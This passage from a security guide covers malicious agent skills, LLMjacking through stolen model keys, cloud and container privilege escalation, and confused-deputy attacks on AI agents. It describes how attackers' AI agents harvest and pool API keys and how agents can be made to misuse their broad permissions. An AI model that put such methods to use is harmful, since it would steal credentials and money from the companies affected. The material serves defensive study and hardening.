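People reviewed only skills that software had flagged, so each search could have missed other malicious skills. The counts also depend on what researchers call malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues and confirmed clear malicious intent in only 95. The rest were harmless, risky without evidence of bad intent, or too unclear to judge.

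A single attacker can also change the totals considerably, as one was responsible for 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues reported. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, the public collection for the OpenClaw agent, and found that attackers republish the same skill under new names. Blocking a skill by name is therefore a weak defence.

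Some collections scan skills before listing them, but *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three collections that claimed to have security checks. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The best detector used by a public collection missed 4.9% and flagged 17.8%. Researchers had built most of the malicious test skills, so the rates may differ for real attacks.

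Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false warnings when malicious skills are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 skills were malicious, close to the rate after the recheck, the best detector would catch 93 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 70 would be correct. People who see that many false warnings may start to ignore the detector.

The scanners on ClawHub also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three of them gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people also reviewed a sample from a pool of 276 skills, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. That category is broader than malicious skills, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 7.0% above, but it does show that a clean scan can't replace human review of a skill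 with access to important data.

### Accepting a new model or tool

A team can use the same six steps for a model, dataset, container image or agent tool. The team should follow the steps in order and record who approved the result.

1. Confirm the source. Follow a link from the publisher's own website instead of searching for the name on a public hub. Popularity is poor evidence, because Kraishan found almost no correlation between an MCP server's stars and its security problems. MITRE also warns that attackers build up good reputations before publishing malicious updates.

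2. Pin the exact version. Record a hash for each file or container image, keep an internal copy, and check the publisher's signature if there is one. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, save its host and full definition instead, so that software can detect changes to either.

3. Scan it before opening it. Prefer model formats that contain only data, and reject anything the scanner can't read. A person should also read the templates, configuration files and tool descriptions. To test this step, submit a harmless file that the scanner ought to flag and confirm that the process stops.

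4. Isolate the first run. Use a fresh sandbox with no real credentials and no open internet connection. Add fake credentials and watch for any attempt to read or send them. Then test the model or tool on examples from the organisation's own work. A quiet test isn't proof of safety, because malicious code can wait for a later date and may be able to escape a container.

5. Grant few permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of scanners which noted that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it grants too much authority. Tarn's email sorter needs to read a message and return a label. It doesn't need the gateway key, the customer database or permission to send email.

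6. Review every update before it reaches a live system. Turn off automatic updates, compare the new files, definitions, hosts and permissions with the approved ones, and repeat the scan and the isolated run. The MCP registry doesn't record changes to tool definitions, so the team has to compare them with its saved copy. Among the servers that changed their registry entries, Kraishan found that at least half first did so within a day. If a live system is running a file whose hash isn't on the approved list, an update has bypassed the review.

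## Stolen keys, tokens and accounts

The attackers who compromised Axios and LiteLLM used stolen credentials to get in, and the LiteLLM malware then collected more. Anyone who holds a working credential can log in without deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw. MITRE calls this technique valid accounts (AML.T0012 in ATLAS, T1078 in ATT&CK). In an AI system, the credential is often a key to a language model, and a thief can use or resell that key immediately.

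### How the types of credential differ

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its account. An access token works similarly, but a login service issues it after checking someone's identity and usually limits it to certain actions, called scopes. A browser sends a session cookie to show that its user has already logged in. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on using temporary credentials from the cloud platform.

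| Credential | Usual lifetime | Usual scope | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | No end date unless someone sets one | Often every model and service in a project | Delete the key at the provider |
| Access token | Minutes or hours, though some personal tokens last for months | The scopes its owner approved | Cancel the token and any refresh token that came with it |
| Session cookie | Hours to weeks | Everything the user can do in that application | End the user's sessions, since a new password may not be enough |
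| Temporary credentials for a cloud role | Often about an hour | The role's permissions | Block sessions that began before a given time, or wait for them to expire |

A thief who steals a refresh token can use it to get new access tokens without logging in, and may keep access for weeks. An intruder who controls a machine that uses a cloud role can also keep requesting new temporary credentials. Short credential lifetimes therefore help most when the thief has no way to renew the stolen credential.

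### Why a stolen login looks normal

A service checks whether a credential is valid and what it permits, but it can't identify who is using it. FortiGuard Labs research republished by Red Sky Alliance found this in Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service for running AI models. Bedrock can't distinguish a request made with a stolen identity from a legitimate one. The thief doesn't cause failed logins or need to install malware, so the attack may not trigger the usual alerts.

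The circumstances of the login may still look odd. In *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, Tredger (2026) reports that Allan Juma of the security company ESET recommends looking for sudden jumps in use and for logins from countries where a company has no staff. Location alone is a weak sign, because thieves can rent servers almost anywhere.

The order of requests can be more revealing, because a company's own software is normally set up to use a particular model, while a thief has to find out which models the account offers. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then runs one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate Bedrock software uses roles with short-lived credentials, so this combination is unusual. A developer trying out a new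 account could also trigger the rule, so an alert doesn't prove theft, but it is a reason to call the key's owner.

### Where credentials leak

Developers sometimes paste a key into code for a quick test and later publish the code. Deleting the key from the latest version doesn't remove it from the repository, which keeps earlier versions. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* that in August 2026 the company Truffle Security counted more than 9,300 leaked AWS keys that had surfaced since August 2022. The company described the keys as publicly accessible and active.

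That figure counts cloud keys, and only some of them would have permission to run AI models. But a key can become more useful to thieves after it leaks. An administrator's key from 2022 may be able to run models today on Bedrock, which didn't exist then.

Configuration files, including the settings of coding agents, are another common source of stolen credentials. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how two researchers ran decoy servers offering fake AWS credentials that sent an alert when used. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried to run Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft. The operator's software also looked for the settings files of several coding agents and for lists of MCP servers. It disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers, so filtering visitors by the name they give is a poor defence.

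An assistant's document collection can contain keys too. In November 2025, an intruder found working AWS credentials in public storage that held documents for a retrieval system, according to Sysdig, a cloud security company. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* adds that the keys were long-lived and belonged to a user with read-only access. The intruder still became an administrator by adding code to a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. Making the storage private would have kept outsiders from getting the keys this way, but an assistant could still show a key to any employee whose question retrieved the document containing it.

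Malware can collect keys from an employee's laptop, often after a phishing message. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (May 2026) described malware that took language-model keys. Only 3 of 93 antivirus products flagged it as suspicious at the time. The finding is a good reason not to rely on antivirus software alone, though JetStream sells protection for these keys.

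Keys can also leak from the text that people and agents send to a model. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and AWS credentials to widely used AI services. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders later opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence that intruders had compromised some providers and that some companies in model marketplaces had read customers' prompts without permission.

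*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many such companies, dropped the three and stopped listing 125 of its endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) as keeping no customer data. Stolen prompts can contain keys, because a coding agent may send a whole configuration file to its model while fixing a bug. Keys therefore shouldn't be in any file that an agent can read.

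An AI gateway can leak many credentials at once. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway and found that the intruder had searched the running program's settings for model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and its database connection details.

### How LLMjacking grew from 2024 to 2026

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024, by analogy with cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. At first, thieves ran models that the victim had already switched on. According to CyberInsider, they soon began switching on models themselves, and using the best models of the time could cost the victim over $100,000 a day. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 Bedrock requests on 11 July 2024 alone.

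By early 2026, criminals had divided up the work of finding exposed AI services, checking which ones worked and reselling the access. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoys between December 2025 and January 2026 and named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar, Techzine reports. The attackers' marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers through Telegram and Discord, according to Red Sky Alliance. Because the recorded sessions targeted decoys, they don't show how many companies lost money.

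Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. It is based on investigations at victims in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, including financial services, retail, technology and transport companies.

The thieves started with model keys, cloud credentials or active sessions, some of which they found in public GitHub repositories. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several cases in which the victim had not used the cloud platform's language models before the thieves switched them on. A company can therefore be a victim of LLMjacking without having its own AI system. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of cloud language-model services as a critical incident.

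A group that Google calls UNC6993 used stolen keys to create more keys and switch on related services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around per-account request limits, and watched the cost rise on the victim's billing page. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on both cases. Deleting the first stolen key wouldn't have ended either attack, because the attackers had already made new credentials.

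According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), Google observed charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before victims cut off access. TechRadar's article also states that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, which would be at least $1 million an hour, far faster than any case it describes.

Stolen access often reaches its final users through what Google calls an LLM mixer, a gateway that pools many stolen keys, sends each customer's request through one of them and measures their usage. If a victim revokes a key, the mixer can switch to another, so customers may not notice. The pooling also hides where requests come from.

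*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one resale service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month. A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to Tredger. Google believes Jet Night relies on stolen keys. The price supports this, since a reseller who paid for heavy use of the best models would lose money at $60.

### What Amazon's decoys recorded

On 13 November, AWS published evidence from MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys. From 3 October to 5 November, some of the decoys posed as services that run language models, and attackers' AI agents began using them as their own source of model responses. In doing so, the agents sent Amazon their instructions, records of the tools they had used and notes on what they had found, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026).

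The attackers ran the agents with ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates security testing. The agents looked for AI gateways and chat applications that were open to the internet, copied the providers' keys stored inside, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. They often got in through basic mistakes, such as unfinished installations, default administrator passwords and management pages with no login.

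The agents graded a lead as level 1, a working key as level 2, and readable data or a spendable balance as level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, probably because they expected the owner or other thieves to have found them first. Truffle Security's count shows that many old keys still work, so owners shouldn't rely on thieves ignoring them.

| | Google's report | Amazon's report |
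|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Investigations at victims | Agents' messages to decoys |
| Main source of keys | Public code, stolen credentials and active sessions | Exposed gateways and AI applications |
| What thieves did with the access | Ran their own work or resold it | Paid for more searches for keys |
| Scale | Over $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total | Hundreds of targets, with few details about victims |

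Google's report is better evidence of losses than Amazon's, which better shows how the thieves choose and test keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon's records come from decoys, not a victim's investigation. The records therefore show that the agents targeted hundreds of organisations, but not how many lost keys. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that Amazon has only moderate confidence in a link to a Chinese group.

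Other evidence supports Amazon's account of automated searching and testing. According to O RLY CYBER's (2026) summary of Datadog's research, some thieves check that an AWS key works, list the models it can reach, send a prompt of a few words and look up how much credit the account has. These checks cost almost nothing, so they may not show up on a bill. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for AWS credentials, and related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

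### Calculating the loss

Google's largest case involved more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in charges. If both figures describe the same eight hours, the rates are:

- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = about $2 a call
- 500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds = about 17 calls a second
- $1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = about $125,000 an hour

The two figures may not cover the same period. Tredger attributes both to one attacker, while Sugue reports them as separate points. Two dollars is a high price for a call, although calls that process long documents or run agents can cost that much. Google's published daily figure is also only "exceeding $100,000", which would be odd if one victim had lost almost ten times that in a working day. The rate of $125,000 an hour is therefore better treated as a bad case to plan for than as a typical one.

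A victim's loss is roughly the thief's spending rate multiplied by the time until the stolen access stops working. The table gives this estimate for the bad case, for a theft that costs $100,000 a day, and for a company such as Tarn with a cap of $100 an hour. The estimates are for a thief who always spends as much as possible.

| Time until revocation | Bad case, $125,000 an hour | $100,000 a day | Cap of $100 an hour |
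|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10,400 | $350 | $100 |
| 1 hour | $125,000 | $4,200 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $1,000,000 | $33,300 | $800 |
| 60 hours, about a weekend | $7,500,000 | $250,000 | $6,000 |

A company without a spending cap has to react within minutes to keep the loss small, even at night. Tarn, which has a cap, would lose $6,000 if nobody noticed a theft until Monday. Adding a daily cap of $500 would reduce the loss to between $1,500 and $2,000, depending on how many calendar days the theft spans.

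A spending cap needs to block requests once spending reaches the limit. A budget alert only sends a message, and billing figures often lag behind usage. Tredger reports that Google advises using both alerts and caps, and having security staff as well as the finance department review billing data.

If Tarn sets a cap only in its gateway, a thief who copies a provider's key can avoid it by calling the provider directly. A cap on each service account wouldn't stop the attacker who kept creating new ones, so the cloud project as a whole needs a cap too. Services that Tarn doesn't use should have a cap of zero. The people and programs that can create keys shouldn't be able to raise any of these caps.

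### Harms beyond the bill

A stolen session cookie exposes saved conversations, which may contain contracts, source code or passwords. A key that can only send requests to a model normally doesn't give access to old chats, but one with broad permissions may give access to the uploaded files, past requests and custom models that some provider accounts store. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that the danger is greater when a key also gives access to custom models, internal prompts or sensitive data.

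A thief who can change an agent's settings can do more lasting damage, because they could add a malicious tool or a standing instruction that stays in place after the owner replaces the stolen credential. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. One intruder stole the server's credentials and then tried to misuse its agent.

Stolen write access to a model registry is even worse, because the thief can replace a model that other systems fetch by name. Revoking the credential stops the charges, but the altered model stays in use until someone replaces it. After such a theft, the owner should compare every model with its recorded hash and every agent's settings with an approved copy.

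Criminals' requests also appear under the victim's name, so the provider may suspend the victim's account for abuse. According to TechRadar, one attacker used stolen access to host AI agents and installed a backdoor that queried a language model before running commands.

People who buy stolen access are also at risk, because every prompt passes through the reseller's system, where criminals can copy it. Red Sky Alliance notes that some resellers present the access as an ordinary chatbot subscription, so customers don't know it is stolen. A company should therefore forbid staff to use cut-price AI accounts for work, and David suggests treating any price far below the provider's own as a warning sign.

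### What each control costs in use

| Control | What it does to a stolen credential | Where it falls short | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Makes a copy useless within hours | The thief may use the copy at once or steal whatever renews it | Programs must keep fetching new credentials and may stop if the issuing service fails |
| Narrow scope | Limits the thief to certain models, data or actions | Permitted actions can still be expensive or harmful | Staff manage more keys, and new features fail until someone grants access |
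| Network limit | Makes a copy fail from other addresses | It doesn't stop an intruder on a permitted machine | Someone must update the list whenever servers or suppliers change |
| Spending cap | Limits the charges | It doesn't protect data | Heavy legitimate use, or a thief, can reach the cap and cut off customers |
| Secret scanning | Finds exposed copies so that the owner can revoke them | It misses unfamiliar formats and places nobody searches | Staff must check false alarms and replace every real key it finds |

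The thefts that hrbrmstr recorded show the limits of short credential lifetimes, since a credential that lasted an hour would still have worked ten seconds after it was stolen. As with publishing tokens, short lifetimes mainly protect against copies that thieves find later. Scanning code for keys after publication has a similar weakness, so scanning works best when it rejects code containing a key before the code leaves the developer's machine.

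A cap can let a thief disrupt the victim's service. If all of Tarn's software shared one key, a thief could use up the allowance at the start of every hour and leave the support agent unable to answer customers. Giving each application its own key and cap limits the outage to one application and lets Tarn identify which key leaked.

Multi-factor login protects the accounts people use to create keys and change limits, but it doesn't protect an API key that a program sends by itself. Google recommends phishing-resistant types of multi-factor login. After a cryptojacking campaign in late 2025, AWS recommended multi-factor login, temporary credentials and minimal permissions, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*.

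Agents need further protection because they may reveal keys they can read. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a proxy that gives an agent a fake AWS key. When the agent makes a request with the fake key, the proxy checks the request, signs it with the real credentials and records the action. An attacker who gets the agent to reveal its key can't use it elsewhere. The proxy doesn't stop harmful requests that its rules permit, and it is a valuable target because it holds the real credentials.

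Tarn could combine several of these controls at little cost. The engineer would log in to the gateway with a passkey and receive a token that expires at the end of the day and can't be used to view the providers' keys. Each key would have a cap set at the provider and, if the provider offers that restriction, would work only from the gateway's address. A thief who copied the laptop's token could use the gateway for a few hours, within the cap, but couldn't take the keys and sell them.

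A team can test these limits with a spare key that has a very low spending cap. The key should fail when the team tries it from an outside address, on a model it isn't meant to reach, after it expires, or after spending has passed the cap. The team should also put a dummy key in a test repository and time how long the scanner takes to report it.

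## Privilege escalation through cloud roles, secrets and containers

A stolen credential often permits too little to be useful by itself. One intruder with read-only AWS keys gained administrator access through a Lambda function that had broader permissions.

In vertical escalation, an intruder gains a stronger role. In horizontal escalation, the intruder reaches another user's resources, though that user may have no more permissions than the intruder. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* uses the example of Linux, where a flaw can give an ordinary user either another user's resources or root access, which is full control of the machine. Checking who holds administrator rights may reveal vertical escalation but will miss horizontal escalation. On a service that runs models for many companies, horizontal escalation can expose a competitor's model weights.

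An intruder can escalate privileges through a job that runs under an account with more privileges, a secret they can read with their existing access, or a flaw in the container running their code. None of these methods requires deceiving a language model.

### Jobs that run under a stronger account

A training job can run for days and needs large datasets, so AI platforms usually run it under a service account instead of the account of the person who started it. Anyone who controls the job's code can use the service account's permissions. The same problem can affect endpoints that serve finished models and notebooks (documents containing code that often runs on a remote machine).

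OpenShift AI is Red Hat's platform for training and running models on a cluster, a group of machines that work as one system. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* describes a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account, such as a data scientist using a notebook, become administrator of the whole cluster. The cause was one over-broad permission. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical privilege escalation flaw in Red Hat OpenShift AI enables cluster takeover*, every logged-in user had the role for creating batch jobs. On Kubernetes, the software beneath OpenShift, someone who can create a job in one area of the cluster can normally run it under any of that area's service accounts, some of which are very powerful.

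Red Hat scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but rated it Important instead of Critical because the attacker needs an account first. That requirement offers little protection to an organisation with many data scientists, since one phished login would be enough. Version 2.16.3 fixes the 2.16 series, and a separate update covers 2.19 and later. Administrators who can't update yet can remove the job-queue component from 2.16 or, on later versions, remove the role from the group of all users.

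Google regards a similar weakness in its Vertex AI platform as intended behaviour. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined clusters that run Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a root session on a cluster's main machine and obtain a token for the service account that Google attaches to it. With the token, the user could read and write files in storage and records in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but couldn't change anyone's permissions.

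In a second path, an attacker with permission to update a hosted agent could reach the saved chats and memories of the project's agents. Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended", and the defaults were unchanged when they published in January 2026, so customers have to restrict the permissions themselves. Shparaga and Hasson recommend letting people view Ray clusters only if they need the computing machines, and tightly limiting who can update agents.

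Microsoft gave a similar answer about Azure Machine Learning. Orca Security found that the service keeps the scripts that run its pipelines in a linked storage account. Anyone who can write to that account can change a script, which then runs with the permissions of the machine that executes it. Under default settings, an attacker could use this to take control of a company's whole Azure subscription, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service*. Microsoft did fix a related flaw that let someone with the Reader role run code in other people's notebooks, which NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes.

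The pattern also occurs outside AI. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines* describes an event-routing service that let users create a pipeline running as any service account in the project, even without permission to act as that account.

Over-broad roles are common in ordinary cloud software. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions granted to 789 AWS Lambda applications with those their code needed. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications, and 18.8% had unneeded permissions that an intruder could use to escalate privileges. The applications were open-source projects built with one deployment tool, so the rates on companies' AI platforms could be higher or lower.

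### Secrets that lead to stronger access

An intruder with few permissions can usually still read some files, settings and logs, and any credential in them adds its permissions to the intruder's. MITRE records a case in which researchers found Ray clusters open to the internet whose interface for submitting jobs required no authorisation. The clusters held server login keys, OpenAI and Hugging Face tokens, payment-service tokens and keys for several clouds. An intruder could have used these credentials to move from a machine used only for computing into the owner's other accounts.

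Secrets other than logins can also allow escalation. Amazon's library for its SageMaker machine-learning platform stores code that a pipeline will run later, and signs it with a secret key so that the pipeline can detect changes. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-83551* (1 September 2026) disclosed that the library kept this key unencrypted in the pipeline's definition. Someone who could view the definition and overwrite the stored code could sign a replacement, which would run in another user's pipeline. This is horizontal escalation, and also vertical if the other user's pipeline has a role with more permissions.

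The same library had similar flaws earlier in the year. *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers one in which a training job's description revealed a signing key. The flaw scored 8.5 on CVSS version 4 and 7.2 on version 3, and releases 3.2.0 and 2.256.0 fixed it. According to OSV, an attacker's code could run on the victim's side when the victim fetched the job's results. In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed another case of sensitive information stored unencrypted, in the part of the library that prepares models for use.

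A team that updated in February therefore can't assume it is safe from the September flaw. Administrators often freely grant permission to view job descriptions because viewing changes nothing, but in these cases an attacker needed only that permission and permission to overwrite files in storage. A team can restrict the overwrite permission without waiting for a new release.

### From a container to the host

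A container separates a program from others on the same machine, but containers share the host's operating system. MITRE warns that an intruder who escapes to the host (AML.T0105) may also reach the other containers on it. GPU providers often put several customers' containers on one machine to make full use of expensive chips, so a single escape can give an intruder both higher privileges on the host and access to other customers' containers.

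Containers need extra software to use a GPU, commonly the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a flaw in this toolkit. A helper program with full privileges on the host accepted settings from a container's image while the container was starting. A malicious image could use this to gain root access to the host and then take or alter other customers' data and models.

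The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had a severity score of 9.0 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Version 1.17.8 fixed it, and administrators who couldn't update could switch off the helper. Wiz points out that a vulnerable host didn't need to be exposed to the internet, because the attack arrived inside an image. Hosts running images from public or untrusted sources were the most urgent to update.

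Wiz, which sells cloud security software, also recommends never relying on containers alone to separate customers. A later flaw in the toolkit, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, supports this advice. The toolkit checks something before using it, but an attacker with low privileges could change it in between to run code, gain higher privileges and alter data.

This flaw scored 8.5 and is harder to exploit because it depends on timing. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the date of the public record and lists all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. A host last updated to 1.17.8 in 2025 is therefore vulnerable. Red Hat offers no workaround, so the owner has to install version 1.19.1.

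Weaknesses in the hardware can also break the separation between users. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. The attack alters the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. An ordinary user's program can then read and change the GPU memory of every other program.

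The researchers copied encryption keys and language-model weights from that memory. They also changed part of NVIDIA's software there, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition and other models from as much as 80% to zero. Finally, they corrupted data belonging to the GPU's driver, which has high privileges on the host, and gained root access to the machine.

The attack worked on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers rent out, with error correction switched off. Error correction repairs changed bits but can slow the card by up to 10% and take 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this type. They knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on the different type of memory used in large data-centre GPUs. Turning on error correction is a sensible first step, although researchers have changed bits in CPU memory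 protected by it. NVIDIA, which learned of the attack in November 2025, replied only that it might update its security notice.

### The matching ATT&CK techniques

ATLAS lists four privilege escalation techniques. Two concern language models or agents, and the other two, valid accounts and escape to host, apply to escalation through cloud roles, secrets and containers. ATT&CK covers these routes in more detail.

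| What the intruder does | ATT&CK technique | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches a stronger role to a job, or takes one on temporarily | Temporary elevated cloud access (T1548.005) | None | Privilege escalation |
| Uses a software flaw to gain permissions | Exploitation for privilege escalation (T1068) | None | Privilege escalation |
| Breaks out of a container | Escape to host (T1611) | AML.T0105 | Privilege escalation |
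| Reads secrets in files, notebooks or settings | Unsecured credentials (T1552) | AML.T0055 | Credential access |
| Copies credentials from a machine's memory | OS credential dumping (T1003) | AML.T0090 | Credential access |
| Uses a stolen token on another system | Application access token (T1550.001) | AML.T0091.000 | Lateral movement |

Both catalogues put stored secrets under credential access, the tactic of stealing credentials. A team that reviewed only the privilege escalation techniques would miss stored secrets, which are often the easiest way to gain higher privileges.

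### Two harmless logins at Tarn

Suppose Tarn retrains its email sorter on a cloud platform. Each training job loads one data file, which the person starting the job selects by name. An outside contractor who labels old emails can upload data files, and a junior analyst can start jobs, but neither can do both. Tarn still accepts pickle files, so a malicious data file could run code when a job loads it.

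The job uses a role that an engineer copied from an older project. The role can read and write everything in Tarn's cloud storage, including backups of the customer database, the support agent's settings and a file containing the gateway's administrator key. The table compares what an intruder could gain with each login to what they could gain with a narrow role that can only read the labelled emails and save a draft model.

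| Stolen login | With the narrow role | With the over-broad role |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's | Can upload a file that no job loads | The same |
| Analyst's | Can rerun jobs on existing files | The same |
| Both | Can copy the labelled emails and damage a draft model | Can copy every customer's records and the gateway key, and change the live agent's settings |

On Tarn's map, an intruder can use the edge from the upload folder to the job's role only with the permissions of both logins, so a reviewer who tested each login separately would miss it.

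Banning pickle files would close this path, but a malicious package in the training software could still use the role. Narrowing the role's permissions limits the damage however the code gets in. This includes the case where the analyst selects the contractor's file by mistake and the intruder would need only one stolen login.

### Reviewing roles, secrets and containers

The review starts by listing every job, notebook and endpoint, and the account each one runs under. The team then lists everyone who can influence what each one runs, including people who can start it, edit its code, write to the storage it loads code or data from, or open a session on its machine. In the Vertex AI and Azure cases, a list of only those with permission to start jobs would have missed some of these people.

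Two subtractions then reveal different problems:

- Permissions of the job − permissions its code needs = permissions to remove
- Permissions of the job − permissions of a person who can influence it = permissions that person could gain

Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions each function had with those it needed. In one of their examples, five functions shared a role with six permissions, although each function needed only one. Separate roles would remove five-sixths of each function's permissions. Even a training job with only the permissions it needs may have access to private data that the analyst who starts it isn't allowed to see. In that case, a second person should approve the code and data before the job runs.

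On AWS, a permission called PassRole lets a person attach roles to a job, so the comparison should cover every role that person can attach, as well as the one the job uses now. To test the result, the team can use an account with the same permissions as that person to run a job that tries to open a harmless file reserved for administrators. The attempt should fail. The team should repeat the comparison regularly because cloud providers change their ready-made roles. For example, AWS accidentally gave its support role permission to read stored files in December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta.

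Training and serving should have separate accounts. A training job needs to read data and save draft models, while an endpoint usually only needs to read one approved model. A third account, which neither can use, should move approved models into service. An intruder who takes over the endpoint then can't copy the training data, and one who takes over a training job can't replace the live model. The team can check this by trying each action from the account that should be blocked.

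Secrets should stay out of container images and notebooks because deleting them later may not fully remove them. An image consists of layers, so a key deleted in a later layer can remain in an earlier one. A notebook saves its code's output, so a key displayed once can stay in the file. Moving keys to environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, gives limited protection. In an exercise recorded by MITRE, a researcher whose malicious model had run on a victim's machine searched both environment variables and notebooks for keys. A job should instead receive a short-lived credential that covers only its own task. To check for leaks, the team can put a dummy secret in a test job, then search for it, including in job and pipeline descriptions, using the least-privileged account that can view jobs.

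Customers who don't trust each other should have separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system, or separate physical machines for the most sensitive models. The virtual machines shouldn't share a GPU unless the provider can explain how it keeps their GPU memory separate. A company that rents GPUs should ask the provider which kind of separation it uses, which toolkit version is installed and whether error correction is on. A provider can test this separation by starting jobs for two test customers and confirming that the jobs never run on the same virtual machine, even when the service is busy.

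## Privilege escalation through AI agents

An intruder who can make an agent use its broad permissions doesn't need a stronger role or a readable secret. MITRE calls this technique AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053). It exploits a weakness called the confused deputy, which predates language models by decades.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. To collect statistics on how customers used it, the company let the compiler write files in its own directory, which also contained the billing records.

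Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The fault was that the compiler had permissions from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Hardy couldn't blame any line of code. The part that wrote debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there.

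Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had access to that file.

Like the compiler, an agent with its own service account takes requests from people with fewer permissions and uses its own permissions to carry them out. The compiler at least received the file name in a fixed place, whereas an agent works out what to open from free text, some of which may come from strangers.

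### The condition for a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem with a permission relation, R. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a logged-in user and both of these are true:

- (user, target) ∉ R, so the user may not access the target.
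- (agent, target) ∈ R, so the agent may.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to use the HR database, but the agent has permission to use it for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees the salaries without stealing a credential or exploiting a software flaw.

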